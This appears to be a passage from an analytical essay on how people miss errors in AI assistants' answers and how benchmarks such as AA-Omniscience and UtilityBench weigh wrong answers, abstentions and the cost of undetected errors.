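After DPO, Tulu made only about half as many errors, but raters missed a larger proportion of them. Assuming an equal split among correct answers too, accepted correct answers rose from 602 to 767 per 1,000, while rejected correct answers, detected errors and undetected errors all fell. The model is therefore better after DPO at any harm weight, although its verifiability score is lower.

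The equal split is a guess, because the published tables don't give the size of each cell. However the wrong answers divide, undetected errors fell from at least 7.0% of the base model's answers to at most 4.1% of the released model's. The change from SFT to DPO is less certain. With an equal split at SFT, undetected errors would have risen only if about 98% of the errors after DPO were in the FP cell.

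A larger problem is that the cell scores are noisy. A second table in the same paper, which compares different models, gives the released Tulu model a score of 0.506 in the FP cell for GSM8K instead of 0.656. This difference is larger than the fall from 0.717 to 0.602, so the fall is weak evidence about DPO. With the second table's figures, the released model's undetected error share would be 4.3% instead of 3.0%, still well below the base model's.

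On competition mathematics, the verifiability score is misleading in the other direction. From the base model to SFT, Tulu's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 15.7% to 30.6% and its verifiability from 0.691 to 0.755. But the estimated undetected error share also rose, from 14.3% to 16.5%, because raters missed a larger share of the errors and the number of errors fell by less than a fifth. Accepted correct answers rose by about 14 points. If rejected answers do no harm, the break-even weight is about 6.5, so this training step involves the same kind of trade-off as Models A and B.

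### Comparing seven models

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven released models. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest verifiability. The difference was mainly in the wrong answers. On GSM8K, explanations from OLMo2-7B exposed 47% of the errors in the FP cell, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The same estimates for MMLU, again assuming equal splits, are:

| Model | Accuracy | v(bal) | Estimated f | Undetected error share | Accepted correct answers |
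|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 34% | 14.8% | 36% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 51% | 19.1% | 48% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 42% | 15.7% | 45% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 0.639 | 50% | 14.5% | 56% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 86% | 24.6% | 68% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 74% | 17.0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 84% | 14.0% | 80% |

Raters missed most of the errors made by the three models at the bottom of the table, but the undetected error share doesn't rise steadily with accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's errors were about as hard to catch as Grok-4's, yet it has the lowest estimated undetected share because it made far fewer errors. Choosing Grok-4 over OLMo2-7B would add 31 points of accepted correct answers and almost 10 points of undetected errors. The break-even weight for that choice is about 3.2, close to that of Models A and B. Even under the split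 least favourable to OLMo2-7B, its undetected errors only match Grok-4's.

The figures for the strongest models may be too pessimistic. On multiple-choice questions, the grading program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find the chosen letter, so raters may have been right to accept some of Grok-4's "errors". Mistakes in an answer key would have a similar effect, and they matter more as real errors become rare. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on MATH500 was 98.5%, or only three wrong answers in a sample of 200 questions.

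It is also unclear why the errors were harder to catch. A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on questions that raters also find difficult. Raters could then miss a larger share of them even if the model's explanations were no more persuasive. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, but Zhu and colleagues did not.

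Other experiments keep the share of wrong answers fixed by telling an AI system which side to argue. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises one by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which the system argued for the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Judges agreed more often with stronger systems, so their accuracy fell. This is better evidence that more capable systems argue more persuasively, although a model assigned a wrong answer may sound different from one that has made an honest mistake.

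### Changing how an answer is presented

To help raters spot errors, Zhu and colleagues tried rewriting models' explanations as numbered steps, in a more formal style and in simpler language, leaving the answers unchanged. All three lowered verifiability on GSM8K for every model they tried. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain hardly helped either, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

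Adding new information was more successful. In one method, a model compared an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote the explanation to point out disagreements. This raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics benchmarks, but did not consistently raise it on factual questions. For those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and put visible notes beside the doubtful ones. For Tulu on MMLU, the notes would cut the estimated undetected error share from about 15% to 11%. The checker was far stronger than the model it checked, so a developer with access to it might do better to have it answer the questions instead.

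Explanations can help people on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations written by a language model gave the best results. With these explanations, participants agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

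The length of an explanation may also affect whether people spot errors in it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026) asked 24 working adults to judge a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and in seven of them the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted |
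|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

These results are weak evidence that medium-length answers give readers enough to check without overwhelming them. The researchers sorted existing answers into thirds by word count rather than writing each answer at three lengths, and with only seven wrong answers, each group contained just a few of them. One unusually obvious contradiction among the medium-length answers could account for much of the difference. The errors were also unusual in that a reader could catch them by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning. Several participants remarked on a sudden switch at the end, yet people still missed most of the wrong answers.

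### When errors become rare

People may also miss more errors because they expect fewer. People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) gives the examples of weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority view of seven people raised the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote strengthens whichever mistake most people make.

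The effect is partly a change in strictness. When targets are rare, people say "no target" more readily, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. When people check an assistant's answers, the targets are errors. A more accurate assistant would therefore lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as happens from Model A to Model B. Some of this is sensible, because a person who knows an assistant is usually right needs less evidence to believe it and would reject many correct answers by staying as suspicious as before.

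*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether errors become harder to spot as a simulated detection system improves. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, helped by a box that was supposed to mark it. In the main experiment, 208 people each used a system set to one of six accuracy levels, from 50% to 95%. Participants' accuracy rose from 87% with the worst system to 97% with the best, compared with 80% for people who had no help. But with more accurate systems, people missed more of the cases where the box marked the wrong shape and there was no T. These errors should have been easy to catch, because people only had to look inside the box.

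With a 70% accurate system, each person faced 24 errors of two of the three kinds (marking a wrong shape when there was no T, and marking nothing when there was one) and missed about 4.8 on average. With a 90% accurate system, each person faced 8 such errors and missed about 2.4. The share missed rose from 20% to 30%, while the number missed halved. The fall in vigilance did not appear consistently in three follow-up experiments. In one of them, people caught fewer wrongly placed boxes from the 70% accurate system than from the more accurate ones.

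The harm from lower vigilance is also limited. If a successor were more than 88% accurate, people would miss fewer errors than they do with Model A, even if they stopped checking altogether.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that programmers' vigilance can change within minutes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six Python tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed visible checks in another third, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the rest. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

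Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Across all tasks, having seen a visible failure made no difference. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, so the study is better evidence of how quickly a warning's effect fades than of what happens when errors are rare.

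The effect of expectations alone is easier to isolate with an AI reviewer, because researchers can tell it any error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts for wrong figures, with a true error rate of 30%. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft and missed wrong figures in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The reviewer corrected the mistake every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all of the increase came from checking less.

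The reviewer's reaction was reasonable given its prompt, which set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per undetected error. With those figures, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. A developer who overstates an assistant's accuracy could therefore increase undetected errors without changing the assistant's answers. Lower vigilance is most dangerous when people trust an assistant with harder work, where it fails more often, because it did well on easy questions.

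Encouraging people to look things up may not be enough to catch a model's errors. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually but not always right, then let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study with 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

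Epping and colleagues found a more promising remedy in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in practice images with feedback, and varied both the share of these that showed cancerous cells and whether people gave a yes-or-no label or a probability. People missed fewer of the cancerous unlabelled images when half of the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, and giving probabilities helped too. A company could similarly mix known errors into the answers its staff check and reveal them afterwards. But people also raised more false alarms when more of the practice images showed cancerous cells, so staff more alert to errors would probably reject more correct answers too.

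## Benchmarks that charge for wrong answers

Experiments with human raters are slow and expensive, so developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is plain accuracy, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing instead of abstaining. Some newer benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers, so that a model scores higher by abstaining when it is unsure.

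*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy scores are one reason models still make things up, because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth allowed partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

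The same team tested this in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple precaution in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The precaution cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would reject the precaution for all four models.

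### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t) points.

Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* paper.) Net benefit weights harm by the same odds ratio as this penalty, but applies it to a person's decision whether to believe an answer, not to whether the model gives one.

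The penalty isn't set to match the harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that it might ideally be, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Developers would also struggle to agree on the right penalty if the instructions didn't state it. If the instructions state the confidence target, grading is fair even if somebody picked the number at random, and one model can be the best at every target. If they don't, a bold model wins when penalties are small and a cautious one wins when they are large.

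This is a good argument about how to compare models fairly, but it helps a developer less in choosing an assistant. As the *Nature* paper concedes, users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could follow every stated confidence target and still guess freely when none is given.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment didn't follow the targets well. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, and stating a penalty of 1 improved GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging when to abstain.

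### A net score in current use

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index with a fixed penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models had to answer from memory. The index is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

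and abstentions and partly correct answers count as 0. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right. The *Nature* paper says of this kind of score that the 50% threshold doesn't suit every use, though it is arguably better than the 0% threshold that plain accuracy implies. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that took this to mean "answer only if 90% sure" would lose points on questions it could profitably have tried.

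When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* index in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined to answer every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. By the start of November 2026, the leading scores on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Models have improved by more than the difference in scores, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

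Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of questions correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. It would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.5 points.

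An upgrade can also leave the index unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but had a higher "hallucination rate" (72.6% against 63.6%). This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. Wrong answers therefore rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the two versions tied, though any penalty above 1 would have put Fable 5 ahead.

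The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the false positive rate (f). A low hallucination rate means the model usually abstains when it doesn't know. The rate doesn't measure whether a person would notice the wrong answers that remain.

### Giving each question its own penalty

UtilityBench, a benchmark by Lei and colleagues, gives each question its own penalty for a wrong answer (L), an approach that Kalai and colleagues call impractical. Half of its questions are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and programming. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should abstain, ask for clarification or correct the premise.

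A model's response can have four outcomes:

- a correct answer earns 1 point;
- a wrong answer, or any definite answer to an unanswerable question, loses L points;
- an abstention on an unanswerable question earns 1 point;
- an abstention on an answerable question loses C points, normally 2.

If p is the chance that an answer to an answerable question is correct, the model should give it when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

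With C at zero, this is the threshold that Kalai and colleagues use. C reflects the harm of abstaining, so a higher C lowers the threshold. For example, one question asks when a piece of evidence is hearsay, and a wrong answer loses 4.77 points. With C at 2, a model should answer if it is at least 48% sure. Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained, although the question has a standard textbook answer. Another question describes a woman with tremors in both hands and asks the model to choose among four drugs without a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol picked one and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained and gained 1.

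To set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, Lei and colleagues showed language models 18,750 groups of four questions. The models picked the questions in each group where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Two models judged each group, and more models judged it if those two disagreed. The researchers then used these choices to fit a score to each question, with the same type of formula used to train reward models on raters' preferences, and converted the scores into penalties.

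The conversion makes the strong assumption that how consistently judges agree on which question is more harmful shows how much more harmful it is. Under the formula, if one question's cost is three times another's, judges would pick it as the more harmful one about 75% of the time. But nearly everyone would agree that losing $100 is worse than losing $80, and that doesn't make it 50 times worse.

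The human check has the same limitation, because it supports the order of the costs but can't show whether their sizes are right. Twenty-five master's and doctoral students ranked 1,500 of the questions by the same method, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even within groups of similar questions, the two rankings agreed far more than chance would explain.

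Lei and colleagues compare models using a measure called UtilityAUC. They sort a model's responses by its confidence, keep only the most confident ones and replace the rest with abstentions. They calculate the average points at each cut-off, from keeping nothing to keeping everything, then rescale the area under the resulting curve so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. A confident, harmful error lowers the score the most because it is kept at nearly every cut-off. In the main comparison of 20 models, however, the confidence score recorded only whether the model had answered or abstained.

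All 20 models received a hint to answer only if they were confident and had enough information, and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.8232, although it got only 61.72% of the answerable questions right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.97% right but scored 0.7298. In a separate test, turning on reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy by 13.18 points but lowered its UtilityAUC by 0.0569.

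| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | MiMo V2.5, reasoning off | MiMo V2.5, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 309 | 375 | 302 | 368 |
| Answerable: wrong | 78 | 112 | 107 | 109 |
| Answerable: abstained | 113 | 13 | 91 | 23 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 459 | 312 | 410 | 288 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 41 | 188 | 90 | 212 |
| UtilityAUC | 0.8232 | 0.7298 | 0.7477 | 0.6908 |

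Reasoning barely changed the number of wrong answers MiMo gave to answerable questions, and it turned most of the unnecessary abstentions into correct answers. The damage came from unanswerable questions, where wrong answers more than doubled. How much this fault matters depends on how often users ask such questions. However, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's UtilityAUC by about 0.03 and hardly changed that of two other models.

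### How much depends on the mix of questions and the price of abstaining

The benchmark's half-and-half mix of answerable and unanswerable questions was not chosen to match what people ask assistants. A different mix could change the results, as the average points per question show before the sorting and rescaling. With the benchmark's average penalty of 5.1 points per error, GPT-5.6 Sol would beat Gemini 3.6 Flash if fewer than about 9% of questions were unanswerable, and reasoning would help MiMo V2.5 if fewer than about 20% were. On the answerable questions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would lose to Gemini only if the penalty for both models were more than about 7.9 points per error.

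These estimates treat the two models' errors as equally serious on average, which may be unfair to Gemini. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where errors were less serious and hurt it where they were more serious. Even so, much of Gemini's large lead comes from the unanswerable half.

The mix also rewards extreme caution. The published formulas imply that a model that abstained from all 15,000 questions would score at least 0.69 on UtilityAUC, because abstaining is right for half of them and the model would never be penalized for an error. Two of the 20 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, scored lower than that. When Lei and colleagues gave four other models the questions without the hint, all four scored between 0.61 and 0.66, which is also lower than they would have scored by never answering.

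At the normal penalty of 2, an unnecessary abstention counts against a model as much as a wrong answer to the median question. So for half of the questions, a model that knows the question is answerable does best to answer, however unsure it is. But the hint told the models to answer only when confident, so a model that obeyed it could lose points. Kalai and colleagues want to avoid this problem by stating the penalty.

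Lei and colleagues rescored the same responses with penalties from 0 to 64 for a needless "I cannot answer". The order of the models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift more at 8 and changed substantially from 16 upwards. With the penalty for each error again set at 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.6 Flash on average points when the penalty for needless abstention reaches about 10. Few users would find needless abstention that bad, so Gemini's lead is fairly safe as long as half of the questions are unanswerable. The abstention penalty matters much more among answerable questions. If it were zero, the error penalty above which Gemini wins would fall from 7.9 to about 2.

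Compared with the simple hint, telling models to think about the consequences of a mistake raised the score of one of the four models and lowered the scores of the other three. The instruction included no numbers, so the models had to estimate how much harm each error might do.

### Generalised risk

A different approach is to measure the errors that get past a filter. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that give each prediction a confidence score and reject those below a cut-off. They call a wrong prediction that passes the cut-off a "silent" failure. The usual measure, selective risk, is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, whereas their generalised risk is the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted.

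If a human rater replaces the confidence score, generalised risk equals the undetected error share (u), and selective risk equals 1 minus the positive predictive value.

The difference between the two measures matters most when researchers average over all possible cut-offs. Suppose a system makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one has the highest confidence, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one prediction, then 50%, 33% and 25% as it accepts more, for an average of 52%. If the wrong prediction has the second-highest confidence, the average drops to 27%. The same change lowers average generalised risk only from 25% to 19%, because an error adds the same amount at every cut-off where it is accepted. Traub and colleagues found that switching to their measure, average generalised risk, changed how methods for estimating confidence ranked on five of six datasets.

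Generalised risk can't be the only measure for an assistant, because a system that rejects everything has a risk of zero. Lei and colleagues also point out that it can't separate a sensible abstention on an unanswerable question from an unnecessary one. Its other limit is that the model's confidence does the accepting. An error that slips past this filter still has to get past a person, so for an assistant that abstains when its confidence is low,

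u = generalised risk × f,

where f is measured on the answers that the assistant actually gives.

### Charging only for the errors that people miss

All of these scores separate wrong answers from abstentions, but none separates the errors that people catch from those they miss. UtilityBench, for example, had its judges imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer, so L is the harm from an undetected error. Yet the benchmark subtracts L for every wrong answer, as if f were always 100%.

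With a uniform penalty of L for each wrong answer, Model A scores 0.70 − 0.30L and Model B scores 0.78 − 0.22L. Model B scores higher at every penalty because it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but users who judge the answers are better off with Model A when the harm weight is above 3.3.

Measuring f, the share of wrong answers that go undetected, would fix this. If a detected error does no harm, the benchmark should deduct h × f points for each wrong answer, where h is the harm weight. At a harm weight of 4, the deduction is 1.6 points for Model A and 2.8 for Model B. If correct answers also count only when people accept them, the score equals net benefit, which puts Model A ahead at this weight.

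The same correction could change how models rank on a real leaderboard. The table below applies it to the AA-Omniscience figures for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, assuming that people accept every correct answer and that a caught error does no harm.

| | Correct | Wrong | Published net score | Score if people miss 40% of errors | Score if people miss 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 59 | 53 |
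| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 57 | 55 |

Fable 5.1 would lead if people missed less than about half of each model's errors. The share of errors people miss could also differ between the two models, and a change in that share would matter more for Fable 5.1 because it makes over four times as many errors.

Whether a model should answer also depends on f. If rejected answers do no harm, answering is worthwhile when the odds of being right are above h × f / s. At a harm weight of 4, a model should be 80% sure if users believe everything, but only 64% sure if they judge answers as well as Model A's raters do, and 75% sure with Model B's rates. An assistant whose mistakes are easy to spot can therefore guess more often. This assumes that people judge the answers a model is unsure of as well as they judge the rest.

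Abstention can still be worthwhile when users check answers well. With the precaution in the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. If users believed everything, that trade would be worthwhile at any harm weight above about 0.23. With Model A's rates for s and f, the threshold rises only to about 0.53.

Researchers would need to modify existing benchmarks to measure f. AA-Omniscience asks for short, exact facts, such as the heating value of a type of coal. A person who sees only the number has little chance of spotting an error without looking it up, so counting every wrong answer as believed may be close to the truth for such facts. To measure f for ordinary use, raters would need to see the full answer an assistant would normally give and have the same time and tools as users.

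Raters would also need to see errors about as rarely as users do, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Only about 7% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were wrong, so raters would have to judge roughly 14 answers for each error. On a set of 6,000 questions, they would judge about 3,800 answers to see about 270 errors, enough to estimate f to within about 6 percentage points.

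## What an undetected error costs

If rejected answers do no harm, the choice between Models A and B depends on whether the harm weight is above or below about 3.3. UtilityBench's ranking of errors doesn't establish how large that weight should be. Prices, surveys and the consequences of actual mistakes provide some evidence, but the estimates they give vary widely.

### Pricing errors in money

The most direct method is to put everything in dollars and choose the assistant with the lowest expected loss:

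loss per question = price of an error × error rate + price of an abstention × abstention rate + price of time × waiting time + running cost.

If two assistants never abstain and are equally fast, the more accurate one is the better choice when an error costs more than a critical price, which is the difference in running cost divided by the difference in error rate. Suppose Model B costs 2 cents more per answer than Model A and makes 8 fewer errors per 100 answers. Model B is then worth the extra money if an error costs more than 25 cents, which is 18 seconds of work at a wage of $50 an hour. By this estimate, Model B is the better choice for almost any task that a person would otherwise do.

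The calculation assigns the same cost to every error, whether or not anyone catches it, as a fixed benchmark penalty does. At $3 per error, 1,000 answers from Model A lose $900 and 1,000 from Model B lose $660. If instead a rejected answer costs $1, because the user has to do the work unaided, and an undetected error costs $5, Model A's 250 rejected answers and 120 undetected errors cost $850. Model B's 105 rejected answers and 154 undetected errors cost $875, so Model B is the worse choice even before counting its higher running cost. The harm weight in this example is 4, because accepting a wrong answer leaves the user $4 worse off than rejecting it, while accepting a correct answer leaves them $1 better off.

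An error that only means redoing the job costs roughly the wage times the hours. Serious harm is harder to price. Dividing what hospitals and insurers pay in lawsuits over wrong diagnoses by the number of wrong diagnoses can give far too low a figure. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 wrong diagnoses do lasting harm worth $500,000 each, but only one patient sues and receives $300,000. Payouts then average $300 per wrong diagnosis, while the harm averages $10,000.

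Payouts leave out the harm to patients who never learn of the error, can't prove it, or find a lawsuit too expensive or exhausting. That harm may be very large. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. A price based on payouts is reasonable for an insurer's budget, but it doesn't measure what patients lose.

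The denominator should also include only undetected errors. If doctors had caught 600 of those 1,000 wrong diagnoses before acting on them, all the harm would have come from the other 400. The payout per undetected error would then be $750 instead of $300, and the harm per undetected error would be $25,000.

### Asking people what they would trade

Surveys can include losses that no court or insurer pays for. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few stated respects, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The standard version found 85% of cancers and cleared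 95% of healthy people. The other found 95% of cancers but usually raised more false alarms, and the researchers varied the number of false alarms between questions.

The median participant accepted the second scan until it cleared only 50% of healthy people. At the stated cancer rate of 0.2%, that means about 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients. Because 4,250 was the highest number offered, the patients' real limit may have been higher. A quarter of all participants would not name any limit.

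Participants probably did not weigh the harms when they gave these answers. They had heard that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. Accepting 2,250 false alarms therefore means accepting four or five perforations to find one more cancer, which doctors might not be able to cure. Of the 47 participants who at first accepted every increase in false alarms, 16 set a limit after seeing extra slides about the consequences.

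The exchange rate also depends heavily on how rare the disease is. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median participant accepted a 15-point fall in the share of healthy people cleared, a third of the 45 points accepted for cancer. But polyps were 125 times as common in the scenario, so Boone and colleagues report a rate of only 6 false alarms per extra polyp found. That figure is a little high because it counts false alarms among all 5,000 people screened, when only the 75% without polyps can have one. Correcting for this brings the rate down to 4.5. People who respond mainly to the percentages will seem to put enormous weight on each detection whenever the condition is rare.

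A later survey produced a much lower rate of acceptable false alarms per missed cancer. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) asked 250 women to choose 12 times between two imaginary tests and no screening. On average, the women would accept either about 205 more false alarms per 10,000 people screened or 2.59 more missed cancers to prevent one death. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 79 false alarms per missed cancer. But the survey listed deaths separately, so its missed cancers represent only false reassurance and delay, with the number of deaths held fixed. In the bowel study, participants had to include the risk of death in the value of finding a cancer. A developer who used either rate would need to know which harms it includes. Nearly half of the women (117) also found the task difficult or very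 difficult.

Neither rate can serve as a harm weight for assistants. Model A stops being worth using at a weight of 5.25, and no foreseeable assistant with a remotely similar error rate would be worth using at a weight of 79, let alone 2,250. To ask users the same kind of question about AI answers, researchers would have to name a task, such as checking whether two medicines can be taken together, and say what happens to whom when a wrong answer goes undetected. They would also have to use error rates typical of assistants and include the option of not using an assistant.

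One question might offer a choice between Model A, with 630 accepted correct answers and 120 undetected errors per 1,000, and an alternative with 741 accepted correct answers and a varying number of undetected errors. If rejected answers carry no loss and a user switches to Model A when the alternative reaches 142 undetected errors, the user's harm weight is 111 divided by 22, or about 5. This choice would still be hypothetical, and *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a survey of Australian women, warns that people may choose differently when the choice is real and that the first amounts researchers mention can bias answers towards those amounts. A further difficulty with assistants is that the person who benefits from a quick answer is often not the client or patient harmed by an error.

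### Giving people wrong advice on purpose

Experiments observe what people do with bad advice, so they don't rely on hypothetical answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial had 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice had no errors, while the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes in the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, and those who had the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

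Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, only some of the cases were to contain errors, so the fall in the average score understates the effect of one wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

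A harm weight needs a comparison with no advice, but these numbers only compare wrong advice with right advice. If the least experienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, a right suggestion adds about 20 percentage points and a wrong one takes away about 40, so a wrong suggestion does twice as much harm as a right one does good. If they would have rated 70% correctly alone, the figures are about 10 and 50, and the harm is five times the good. The doctors' trial has the same gap, since its comparison group had error-free advice. A third group working without advice would have made both experiments much more useful for estimating a harm weight.

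Even then, the ratio would only compare the number of wrong ratings with the number of right ones. Measuring harm also requires estimating what happens to the patient afterward, because an unnecessary biopsy does a different kind of harm from a cancer that grows for another year.

### Court filings and the errors nobody finds

Court records document people who relied on AI and were wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited invented decisions. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a special master (a lawyer the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute) ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that their brief had partly persuaded him until he looked up the decisions it cited and found that some didn't exist.

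These sums are a poor guide to the harm weight. A court sets a fine to punish and deter, or to cover the expense of dealing with the error, and does so only after someone has found it. If the special master had not looked up the cases, a false authority might have shaped his order, and this worst outcome would not have appeared in any list of penalties because the firms would have paid nothing.

Invented cases are also unusually easy to expose, because anyone who searches for one won't find it. If an assistant misstates the holding of a real case, the same search may not reveal the error. A rising count of sanctions could mean that lawyers are making more of these errors, or only that judges and opponents are checking more often.

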